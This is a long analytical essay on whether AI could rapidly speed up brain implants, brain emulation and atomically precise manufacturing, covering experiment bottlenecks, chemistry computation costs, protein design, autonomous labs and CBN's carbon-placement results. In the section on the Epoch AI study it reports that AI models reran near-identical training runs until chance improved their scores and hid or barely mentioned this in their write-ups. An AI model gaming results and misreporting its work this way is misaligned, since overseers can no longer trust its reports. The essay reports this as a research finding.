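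Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. They learned to do this through experiments in many industries. AI could have shortened some of the delay, because choosing a better factory layout is partly a matter of thinking, but it could have done less about the need to rebuild the factories.

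Wide availability can also make adoption look faster than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has probably grown a lot since, but they still illustrate that people can try a product long before they reorganise their work around it.

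### Why safety slows the learning

Adoption can take even longer when mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan listed about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these organisations still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that more complex models can fail in ways that developers don't catch in testing.

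The healthcare software company Epic, for example, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

Self-driving cars are probably a closer parallel to brain implants than AlphaZero, a game-playing AI that learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and data from those drives improves the software. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving.

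Brain implants also have to be tested in the real world, and each round of testing involves surgery. Neuralink can't put implants in a million people just to learn faster. Simulation could reduce the number of people needed, but only if it captures how living tissue responds to an electrode over several years. Driving is easier to simulate, because engineers understand roads much better than anyone understands the brain.

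In mechanosynthesis, by contrast, a failed attempt to place a carbon atom harms nobody, so a laboratory can try as often as its equipment allows. Safety would start to slow the work only once someone had a system that could make dangerous products or copies of itself. Scanning a preserved brain also carries little risk to anyone, but recording from a living human brain carries more. Safety is therefore a much stronger reason to expect slow progress in implants than in the early stages of atomically precise manufacturing.

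Kapoor and Narayanan raise another obstacle that does apply to all three fields. Organisations rely on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. A technician may know from experience when a microscope tip is about to fail, and a surgeon may know how hard to press. Developers might have to train AI separately in each field, or even in each organisation.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) responds that companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and include the recordings in the next round of training. In theahura's view, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. This would include physical work, because investors are investing heavily in robotics.

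If theahura is right, a shortage of skilled manual labor won't hold research back for long. That would remove one large bottleneck but leave others, because matching everything a person can do wouldn't make tissue heal faster.

### Which delays depend on what counts as arrival

Kapoor and Narayanan write about the spread of AI itself, not of the things AI helps to invent. An implant designed with AI would face both sets of delays, because laboratories would first have to learn to use the AI well and hospitals would then have to adopt the implant.

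How much slow adoption by hospitals and businesses matters depends on the goal. A brain-computer interface for healthy people would need many customers willing to have surgery, so adoption is a big part of any forecast. A human brain emulation, by contrast, would count as having arrived when one laboratory completed it. One factory that could build large objects to an atomic plan would also be enough, especially if it could make more factories. Slow adoption is therefore little reason to expect the last two technologies to arrive late, although it might delay most of their effects.

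Institutional delays are also partly a matter of choice. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. An AI therefore can't remove them by improving its own design. Their claim is both a forecast and a recommendation. Clinical trial rules, for example, are external to AI, but a government that feared falling behind a rival could relax them.

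Some people would also ignore the rules. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan repeated their argument that product development, changes to working practices and regulation would slow AI's economic effects, but added that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A government that developed nanotechnology in secret could avoid most institutional delays, but it would still have to make the instruments and run the experiments. Physical limits are a more reliable basis than institutional delays for predicting slow progress, because they apply to everyone.

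### The points in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Amodei accepts that experiments take time, and Jones accepts that research could become enormously faster if AI took over most of its tasks. They disagree about whether reasoning and simulation can replace experiments or only help researchers choose better ones, which determines how many rounds of testing a project needs. They also disagree about how long the unavoidable sequence of steps takes in each technology, and the answer for an implant that has to last for years in a living brain tells us little about the answer for a microscope that moves atoms. A third disagreement is about how quickly people and robots could multiply laboratories, instruments and chip factories. If equipment could double every few months, most throughput limits would soon disappear, but if each doubling took several years, those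 limits could slow even a vast number of AI researchers for decades.

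## Whether reasoning and calculation can replace experiments

The more slow experiments researchers have to run one after another, the longer a technology is delayed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, think an AI that reasoned much better than any human would need very few such experiments.

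*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book, accepts that experiments would still matter. It also accepts that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast, because some steps would still take as long as before.

But they expect a fast-thinking AI to avoid much of the waiting. Sometimes earlier observations would already contain the answer, or a quicker test would be just as reliable. The AI could replace one slow, careful test with many quick, rough ones run in parallel. It could also run several tests at once on the same sample and then separate the results, which makes sense if analysis is easy and laboratory time is scarce. If ten explanations remained plausible, it might build a device that works under all ten and skip the test.

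People already use reasoning and calculation in place of some experiments when experiments are expensive. Software engineers release something half-working and then fix it, while the builders of a space probe take great care to get it right before launch. They also equip the probe with general-purpose instruments in case someone later thinks of a new experiment.

The historical examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give are less convincing. The Human Genome Project did most of its mapping in the last two years, which shows that people can work around a bottleneck. But they did it partly with better machines, and the project still took 13 of its planned 15 years. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested it on new observations in 1919, so careful physicists already had good reason to believe it. This is a fair example of using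 old data to answer a new question, but astronomers had been measuring Mercury's orbit precisely for a long time, and nobody has comparable measurements of a molecular machine that doesn't exist yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect experiments to get faster as machines get smaller. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they point out that kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Algae, which they describe as solar-powered factories that copy themselves, can double in number in less than a day. They think an AI could improve on such machinery, because evolution can only make small changes that each help at the time. This is good evidence that molecular machines can work quickly once they exist, but little evidence of how long the first one would take to develop, since researchers would have to do that with ordinary laboratory equipment.

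Yudkowsky (2008) had earlier suggested how short that stage might be. In his scenario, an AI that had solved the design problem would order what it needed from commercial laboratories, some of which advertised 72-hour turnaround, have it sent by courier, and could have nanotechnology about a week later. A week is a reasonable lead time for a single order, but the total depends on how many orders the AI needs. If it needed 200 rounds of a week each, the work would take almost four years.

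### What happened when people tried to build with diamond

The best test case so far is an attempt to build diamond structures by mechanosynthesis. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to assemble complex structures with many tools in parallel by about 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its published work was almost all theory and calculation, and the calculations were competent. Critics of Yudkowsky's view often cite the project's later history.

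One study modelled a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms and presses them onto a diamond surface. The pair would bond to the surface easily, but pulling the tool away without them would be difficult, because the atoms would have less energy if they left with the tool than if they stayed. In simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the pair in place four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation by the same project, the germanium tool worked every time. The two calculations gave success rates of 20% and 100% for the same operation, and only an experiment could show which was right.

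Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental group. His team spent ten months on diamond, starting in 2008, and got a few poorly resolved images of its surface. On silicon, a researcher can restore a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, which went much better. None of the calculations about which tool to use had dealt with this problem. An AI might have foreseen it by reading enough about microscopy, but some obstacles aren't in the literature because nobody has run into them yet.

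One computational physicist concluded from this history that such factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. He thought AI would speed up some calculations and the tuning of microscope tips, but that people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments had failed. More optimistic forecasts have been wrong, such as Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

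Some of the pessimism is now out of date. Cowie and colleagues have placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen positions, although on silicon rather than diamond. Calculation also saved Blue and colleagues much trial and error when they redesigned their molecular tool, but it helped that they had already tested the old one and knew which fault to fix.

### Whether nanotechnology could work the first time

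*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a general argument. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested and documented every chip on it. No such documentation exists for the parts of a non-biological nanomachine. Somebody would have to make the parts and measure how they behave, first separately and then together. An AI could learn more than people do from each measurement, but it would still need somebody to make the measurements.

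The head of a molecular nanotechnology company made a similar argument from experience. Simulations of mechanosynthesis took days or weeks and often didn't match laboratory results. The faster methods left out weak forces that matter at this scale, and failed to predict how the atoms at a silicon or gold surface rearrange. The company head expects better force models, but thinks researchers will have to correct them against years of new experiments.

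Yudkowsky replied in the comments below the post that the same style of argument would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape under many weak forces, and some people told him the problem was hopeless. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near superintelligent, then solved much of it. He had also expected designers to need only a few proteins, chosen because their folding was easy to predict, but AlphaFold could handle natural ones.

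Others added that an engineer doesn't need to predict everything. A tap works even though nobody can calculate the swirls of water inside the pipe. An AI could choose designs with wide safety margins, check calculations that use little computing power against ones that use more, and pursue several plans at once so that one failure wouldn't matter.

These are good replies to the claim that a full simulation is necessary. AlphaFold is a less helpful precedent than it seems, though, because its developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that researchers had measured in laboratories over five decades. It extracted far more from those experiments than anyone had before, but it still needed them. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable archive. The nearest substitute is a large set of calculations, and whether that would be good enough depends on their accuracy.

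Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to run physical tests, and their critics expect it to need fewer tests than people would, so some of the disagreement disappears once both sides say how many experiments they mean. One defender of fast progress gave roughly even odds that a million superintelligent systems could build some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years, but admitted that this was a wild guess. The computational physicist replied that the systems would have to rely on laboratory staff working at human speed or build automated laboratories first.

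### Why accurate chemistry is expensive to calculate

For about a century, physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary chemistry. But electrons repel one another, so the motion of each depends on all the others, and an exact calculation is feasible only for very small systems. Chemists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones require more computation.

The standard high-accuracy method is a form of coupled cluster called CCSD(T). It starts from a simple picture in which each electron has its own orbital, roughly a region where it is likely to be. It then corrects the picture by adding up the effects of electrons moving into empty orbitals singly, in pairs and in threes. The threes are the expensive part. The number of ways to choose three electrons grows with the cube of the system's size, and so does the number of ways to choose three empty orbitals for them.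 For each combination, the computer also has to add up contributions from one more set of orbitals. Multiplying these together gives the seventh power:

cost ∝ N<sup>7</sup>

Suppose the time a calculation takes grows as N<sup>7</sup>, where N is the size of the system. If the calculation takes an hour for one molecule, it takes 10<sup>7</sup> hours, or about 1,140 years, for a molecule ten times as large. A computer a million times as fast could handle a molecule only about seven times as large in the same hour.

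Most chemists use a faster method, density functional theory, whose computing time grows with roughly the cube of the molecule's size. The molecule ten times as large then takes 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This method works with the overall density of the electrons and has to approximate part of how they interact. It often gets the energy barrier of a reaction wrong by a few kilocalories per mole, which is small compared with the 83 or so needed to break a typical carbon–carbon bond. But reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, an error of three kilocalories per mole changes the predicted rate about 150-fold, which could easily determine whether a tool works.

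The computation doesn't have to grow as the seventh power of the molecule's size, though, because electrons that are far apart barely affect each other. Newer versions of coupled cluster treat distant pairs of electrons more roughly, and can handle molecules with hundreds of atoms while losing little accuracy. AI may well find better shortcuts, and nobody has shown where they would stop working for the materials a nanotechnologist would want to use.

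Machine-learned force models have made the biggest difference to speed. Researchers run many quantum calculations, train a neural network to reproduce the forces on the atoms, and then use the network in place of further calculations. In 2025 Meta and its partners released a training set of more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. Models of this kind can run around 10,000 times as fast as the calculations they learned from, and their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2026 researchers can therefore study systems that were far too large for density functional theory a few years ago.

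Accuracy has improved much less. A model trained on density functional calculations reproduces their errors, and it becomes unreliable when atoms are arranged in ways that its training examples didn't cover. A general training set probably won't include a strained tool tip in the middle of breaking a bond. A laboratory could add such cases, but it would need accurate calculations or experiments to find the right answers.

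Simulations are also limited in how much time they can cover. To follow the motion of atoms, a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes a trillion steps, or about 32 years at a thousand steps a second. AlphaFold avoided this by learning to predict the final shape without simulating the folding. Such shortcuts are probably more promising for AI than brute calculation, but they require many training examples.

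### How often designed proteins work

AI has gone further in replacing trial and error in protein design than in any other field. A common task is to design a new protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. With older methods based on physical energy calculations, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find a few that worked.

In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington tested RFdiffusion, an AI program that generates protein structures. The group made 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound to their targets. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported hit rates of between 9% and 88% for its AlphaProteo system on seven targets, but none of its designs bound to an eighth target. BindCraft, an academic program, averaged 46% in results published in 2025. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the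 teams chose different targets and defined success differently. But a hit rate of tens of per cent means a laboratory can order a few dozen designs and expect some to work.

If one design in five works, a team that orders 20 has about a 99% chance of at least one success, so a single round is usually enough. If the team built a machine from ten new parts, with one untested design for each, it would work about once in ten million attempts. If they first tested 20 designs for each part in parallel, they would have about an 89% chance of finding a working design for all ten in one round.

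They would then need another round to find out whether the parts worked together, and more rounds to combine those assemblies into something larger. A high hit rate can therefore reduce each stage to a single round. That is a large saving compared with the way people usually do research, and it supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than their critics tend to allow. But the stages still have to happen in order, so nanotechnology would still take more than one attempt.

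Binding is also fairly easy for a protein because it only requires holding on to something, whereas a molecular machine has to move, release its cargo at the right moment and repeat this reliably. Designers can also borrow from a vast number of natural proteins, but these help much less with machines made of diamond or silicon than with machines made of protein.

### Laboratories that run themselves

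Even if AI still needs experiments, robots could run them faster. The best-known attempt is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Its software proposes a recipe based on published ones, and robots then mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace and X-ray the product. Machine-learning software uses the X-ray data to identify the compounds in the product. If the target compound is missing or scarce, the system chooses another recipe.

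In 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days, and described the compounds as new. It tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced their target. Recipes based on earlier publications produced 35 of the 41 compounds. Learning from its own failures therefore added only six, although a longer run might have given it more to learn from.

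Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The calculations had predicted crystals in which different metals each occupied their own positions. The chemists' main objection was that in many of the actual samples, the metals were probably mixed at random over the same positions, which would make them known compounds. The automated analysis had matched the X-ray patterns to the predicted structures too readily. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better.

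The predictions themselves were also disputed. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to make. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, or ordered versions of compounds that are disordered in reality.

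The critics didn't dispute that the robots could mix and heat powders around the clock, so automation seems to solve much of the throughput problem for this kind of chemistry. The weak point was interpreting the results. If a laboratory runs 21 experiments a day and misreads the results, its software could repeatedly choose the wrong experiments to run next. The usual remedy is for an expert to look at the data. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023 and might now interpret the results well, but people would need to check a sample by hand to find out.

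### Choosing better experiments

Choosing experiments better could also save time, even if each one took as long as before. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill directly in *TasteVal*, which gave AI models eight research problems in machine learning, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested could only design experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI coder, the same one for every model, ran the experiments one at a time on a single H100, for up to 40 hours of computing.

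At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to match a given score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and results varied a lot between them. The trend is clearer, with the efficiency of the best models doubling about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores after the full 40 hours have been doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

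If the same advantage carried over to a laboratory, a project that would have taken 20 rounds of experiments would take about nine. That would be very valuable, but much less than the hundredfold speed-up that the boldest forecasts require. Three more doublings of that advantage would cut the project to one or two rounds, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long or whether it applies outside machine learning.

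TasteVal also includes a more direct test of whether AI can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 experiments from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. For a baseline, they assumed that each score would equal the previous one. They also repeated some experiments with different random starting points to measure how much of the variation was unpredictable noise. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline and the limit set by this noise. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030. AI can't yet predict results well enough for researchers to skip most experiments, even when those experiments are only computer programs.

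In one of the few measurements so far of how far thinking can substitute for experiments, extra thinking helped only modestly. Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model wrote down predictions in advance, searched the literature more widely and used its computing time about 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% more total cost. The interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, have much better thinkers in mind than this model.

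None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a really new method. Most of them tuned or combined published ones. The human experts' submissions didn't contain a new method either, so the reason may be the limit of 40 hours of computing more than a weakness of AI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study that tested invention more directly. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each to find a better way to train a language model, then compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied it from older work. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training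 data did better, but still didn't match it.

The study covered only one problem, and AI is improving quickly, so it doesn't establish a lasting limit. But its result matters for Amodei's argument, which relies on AI making major discoveries such as CRISPR at least ten times as often as people do. Choosing efficient experiments within a known approach won't produce many of those. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar gap in political science. On the *SnyderBench* test, the newest models designed studies that were better than a leading political scientist's published work, but they mostly failed to pick better questions.

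Both TasteVal and the Epoch AI study concern AI research, where experiments are unusually convenient. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score is reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Wet laboratories, where people or robots handle chemicals and living tissue, rarely give such clear feedback, partly because samples can be contaminated.

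Mistakes in interpretation also take more work to catch when the experiments are physical. The strongest human experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In the Epoch AI study, Owen and Bye found that both models had rerun nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and had hidden this or barely mentioned it in their write-ups. Reviewers could catch that by reading the logs. If an AI did the same with an implant or a molecular tool, someone would have to repeat the physical experiment to find out.

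## Nanotechnology and the speed of building with single atoms

Researchers who build with single atoms and molecules have recently published success rates for individual steps, and the time taken to build a whole structure is available for one group's work. These figures allow a rough estimate of how far current methods are from the factories that Cotra and Yudkowsky have in mind, and how much of that gap AI could close.

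### What Drexler proposed

Drexler described atomically precise manufacturing for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* compares the idea to a very fast 3D printer that could make many kinds of goods, though not food. Inside such a factory, stiff molecular devices would hold small reactive molecules in position to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, and press them onto the workpiece at a chosen spot. Drexler envisioned more than a million such operations a second, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the field. Other machines would join the resulting blocks into larger and larger ones. Drexler calculated that the factory could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

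Drexler claims that machines could make a large range of stiff, strong products very cheaply. He told Open Philanthropy that this doesn't include a universal assembler that could make any possible object. He has also called the phrase "atom by atom" a "technically inaccurate popularization" of his idea.

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more precise targets. The minimal target, "core" atomically precise manufacturing, requires nanoscale machines that assemble small molecules into useful products. The target that would transform the economy requires these machines to make a wide range of products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product within three days. Current experiments don't yet meet even the minimal definition, because a full-sized laboratory microscope does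 the positioning and the products have no use.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines couldn't work. He wrote that a machine would have to hold all the atoms around a reaction to control it, and that there isn't room for that many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers. In letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that his machines had no fingers. Like enzymes, they would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react on their own. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Neither man persuaded the other, and many people came to regard Drexler's proposal as chemically implausible. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 essay on what the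 idea could mean for cryonics, points out that Drexler never denied that a factory would need many different reactions, specialised tools and error correction. The two men disagreed about the more basic question of whether a machine could steer a reaction by position at all. Recent experiments by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, show that it can, at least for a few reactions.

### Two places to start

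GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* names scanning probe microscopy and DNA nanotechnology as two active fields of research that could lead towards Drexler's goal, although few academics work on the goal itself. In scanning probe microscopy, researchers position molecules with a very fine probe, while in DNA nanotechnology the molecules assemble themselves.

Drexler himself started with self-assembly. His first paper on nanotechnology, in 1981, proposed designing proteins that would fold into working parts, which could then build better parts. DNA is easier to design with than protein. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a strand of virus DNA about 7,000 units long into shapes such as a smiling face, roughly 100 nanometres across. He mixed it with about 200 short strands, each pinning together two distant stretches of the long one. Random motion brings the strands together,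 so nobody has to position them, and a small test tube makes billions of copies at once.

Self-assembly has hardly any throughput problem, but its materials limit its precision. DNA and proteins are flexible and mostly work in water, so a machine made of them can't easily hold a reactive atom steady to within a fraction of the atom's width. Drexler planned to start with soft machines and use them to build stiffer ones over several generations of machinery.

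A probe, by contrast, can put a particular molecule in a particular place on a hard crystal, but it places only one molecule at a time.

### How CBN places carbon on silicon

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had hoped to build diamond structures by mechanosynthesis, have co-written papers for CBN. The company works on silicon, using an unusual version of the scanning tunnelling microscope.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface. Electrons cross the gap, and the current depends so strongly on distance that a computer can use it to map single atoms. Researchers have also used such tips to move atoms since 1990. The tip is a problem for chemistry, however, because researchers rarely know how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

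Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the sharp and flat sides (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). Their probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200°C for five minutes blunts the point and leaves a clean, flat terrace, typically tens of nanometres across. The sharp objects are tall molecules scattered on the silicon surface below. As the probe passes over them, each molecule produces an image of the terrace, which is where the team builds. When one molecule is used up, the operator moves the probe over another and sees the same patch of the terrace again, without the tip repairs that delayed Moriarty's work on diamond.

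The molecules are also the tools, and each has a rigid cage of carbon atoms in which one germanium atom replaces a carbon. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon surface. The germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms, which an iodine atom caps to keep them from reacting too early. Barrera and colleagues first used this tool to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

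Cowie and colleagues then used the same tool to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, in six stages:

1. Hydrogen atoms cover the probe's silicon terrace. The operator knocks off two of them with voltage pulses, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. Away from the building site, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine cap comes off a tool, which exposes the reactive carbon pair.
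3. The operator lines up the tool with the midpoint between the two silicon atoms and sets the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement drives the reaction.
4. The operator brings the probe and tool together, pulls them apart and takes an image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 50 picometres deeper, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
5. At the right depth, one of the carbon atoms bonds to a silicon atom. As the probe pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair stays on the probe, tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom too.
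6. The operator moves the probe over a fresh molecule and takes a close-up image to check the result.

Stage 5 is another case where calculation alone wasn't enough. The carbon pair is briefly attached to germanium on one side and silicon on the other, and the tool works only if the germanium bond breaks first. In a simplified calculation, the germanium bond was slightly stronger, at 5.200 electronvolts compared with 5.139 for the silicon bond. A designer with only those numbers might have rejected the tool. A fuller simulation of the whole movement correctly predicted that the germanium bond would break first, but experiments were needed to show how often this happened.

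Cowie and colleagues measured four steps that together make a small pattern of eight carbon atoms.

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Add a pair to one of these, making a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Do the same to the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without an error. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Single pairs stayed intact for days to weeks in the cold microscope.

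The four-carbon chains, which nobody had reported before, may matter more than the larger pattern, because a builder has to be able to add to what is already there. But the chains lie along the surface with both ends attached to silicon. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others in three dimensions, and CBN hasn't built anything like that yet.

Preparing the site made the tool much more reliable. When Blue and colleagues used the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen, it deposited its carbon pair in only 54% of attempts. The pair could also land in any of three arrangements, so the team could rarely plan sequences of more than about five steps. Their redesigned tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, which allowed longer sequences. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L-shaped pattern at 77 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen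 can reach.

These results answer Smalley's objection for the reactions CBN has tried, because the tool needs no extra fingers and usually releases what it carries. They also make some of the later scepticism out of date. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the computational physicist who thought nanofactories were at least 60 years away, predates all of CBN's publications on this work. But that estimate also rested on how much else a factory would need, and work with 18 carbon atoms does little to change that.

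### How errors add up

A 93% success rate is very good for a single chemical step, but it is far too low for building anything large without corrections. The chance that 100 steps in a row all work is

0.93<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07%. A laboratory would have to start about 1,400 times to finish once.

The redesigned silicon-removal tool succeeded in all 163 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100 steps would all succeed only 16% of the time. To show that a tool fails less than once in a million attempts, a team would need about three million attempts without a failure, which would take almost six years at one attempt a minute.

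Correcting errors is therefore more promising than avoiding them all, and the share of failures that operators can repair matters more here than a few extra points on the success rate. If operators could always undo a failed step and try again, 100 steps with a 93% success rate would take only about 108 attempts on average. They would finish all 100 steps about 47% of the time if they could undo nine failures in ten, and about 93% of the time if they could undo 99 in 100.

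Some of CBN's failures look repairable. Of the 351 attempts that Cowie and colleagues measured, 24 went wrong. In nine of these, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon behind, and researchers have known since 2017 how to put a single hydrogen atom back on silicon. Another 11 produced features that never recurred and that the team couldn't explain, so nobody yet knows how to reverse them. Blue and colleagues have made one small correction, using another tool to pick up a silicon atom that they had meant to remove but that had stayed loose on the surface.

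A factory could also build small blocks, test them and throw away the bad ones. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, about half of all ten-step blocks would be perfect, so ten good blocks would take roughly 200 steps. Drexler's factory depends on joining such blocks. That requires a reliable method of picking them up and bonding them, which CBN hasn't demonstrated.

### How long one probe would take

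Oak Ridge National Laboratory has given AI control of a similar microscope. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used it to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper. An image-recognition program found the molecules, and a second program assigned each one a target position. A third program, trained by reinforcement learning, chose the voltage, current and speed the tip used to drag each molecule. This program received a reward when a molecule moved closer to its target and a much larger one when the molecule arrived.

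The system arranged 37 molecules in a triangular lattice, which made the electrons at the copper surface behave like those in graphene. Narasimha and colleagues call the process semi-automated. When molecules repeatedly moved the wrong way, the team took this as a sign that the tip had changed, and an operator had to restore the tip before the program could continue. The team also had to retrain the program after fitting a new tip.

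Building the whole lattice took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, with each move taking roughly a minute, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). The article contains text from the US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory. AZoNano first describes the run as 25 hours without a human operator, but later mentions that someone occasionally had to repair the tip, as Narasimha and colleagues also report.

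The Oak Ridge system moves molecules without bonding them to each other, so this isn't mechanosynthesis. Its pace is still a useful comparison, because CBN's method involves similar movements and more checking. To remove one hydrogen atom, for example, Barrera and colleagues typically made four approaches, each deeper than the last, and took an image after each.

A diamond cube 100 nanometres wide, much smaller than a bacterium, would contain about 176 million atoms, since diamond has about 176 atoms per cubic nanometre. At 37 placements every 25 hours, a single probe working day and night would place about 13,000 atoms a year and take about 13,600 years to build the cube. The table compares this with faster ways of working, assuming that each placement adds one atom and that nothing goes wrong.

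| Way of working | Time to build the cube |
|---|---|
| One probe at the Oak Ridge pace | 13,600 years |
| One probe, with every one-minute move working first time | 335 years |
| One probe, one placement a second | 5.6 years |
| 1,000 probes, one placement a second each | 2 days |
| One of Drexler's devices, a million placements a second | 3 minutes |

CBN's tool adds two carbon atoms at a time, which would halve these figures.

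### What AI could improve and what needs new machines

The first two rows of the table show roughly what better control could achieve. The Oak Ridge system made about 24 attempts for every molecule in the finished lattice. If an AI got every move right the first time and the tip never needed repair, the same microscope would work about 40 times as fast. Current AI could probably achieve part of this speed-up. The program that steered the tip was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, so its mistakes are very weak evidence of what a leading 2026 model could do.

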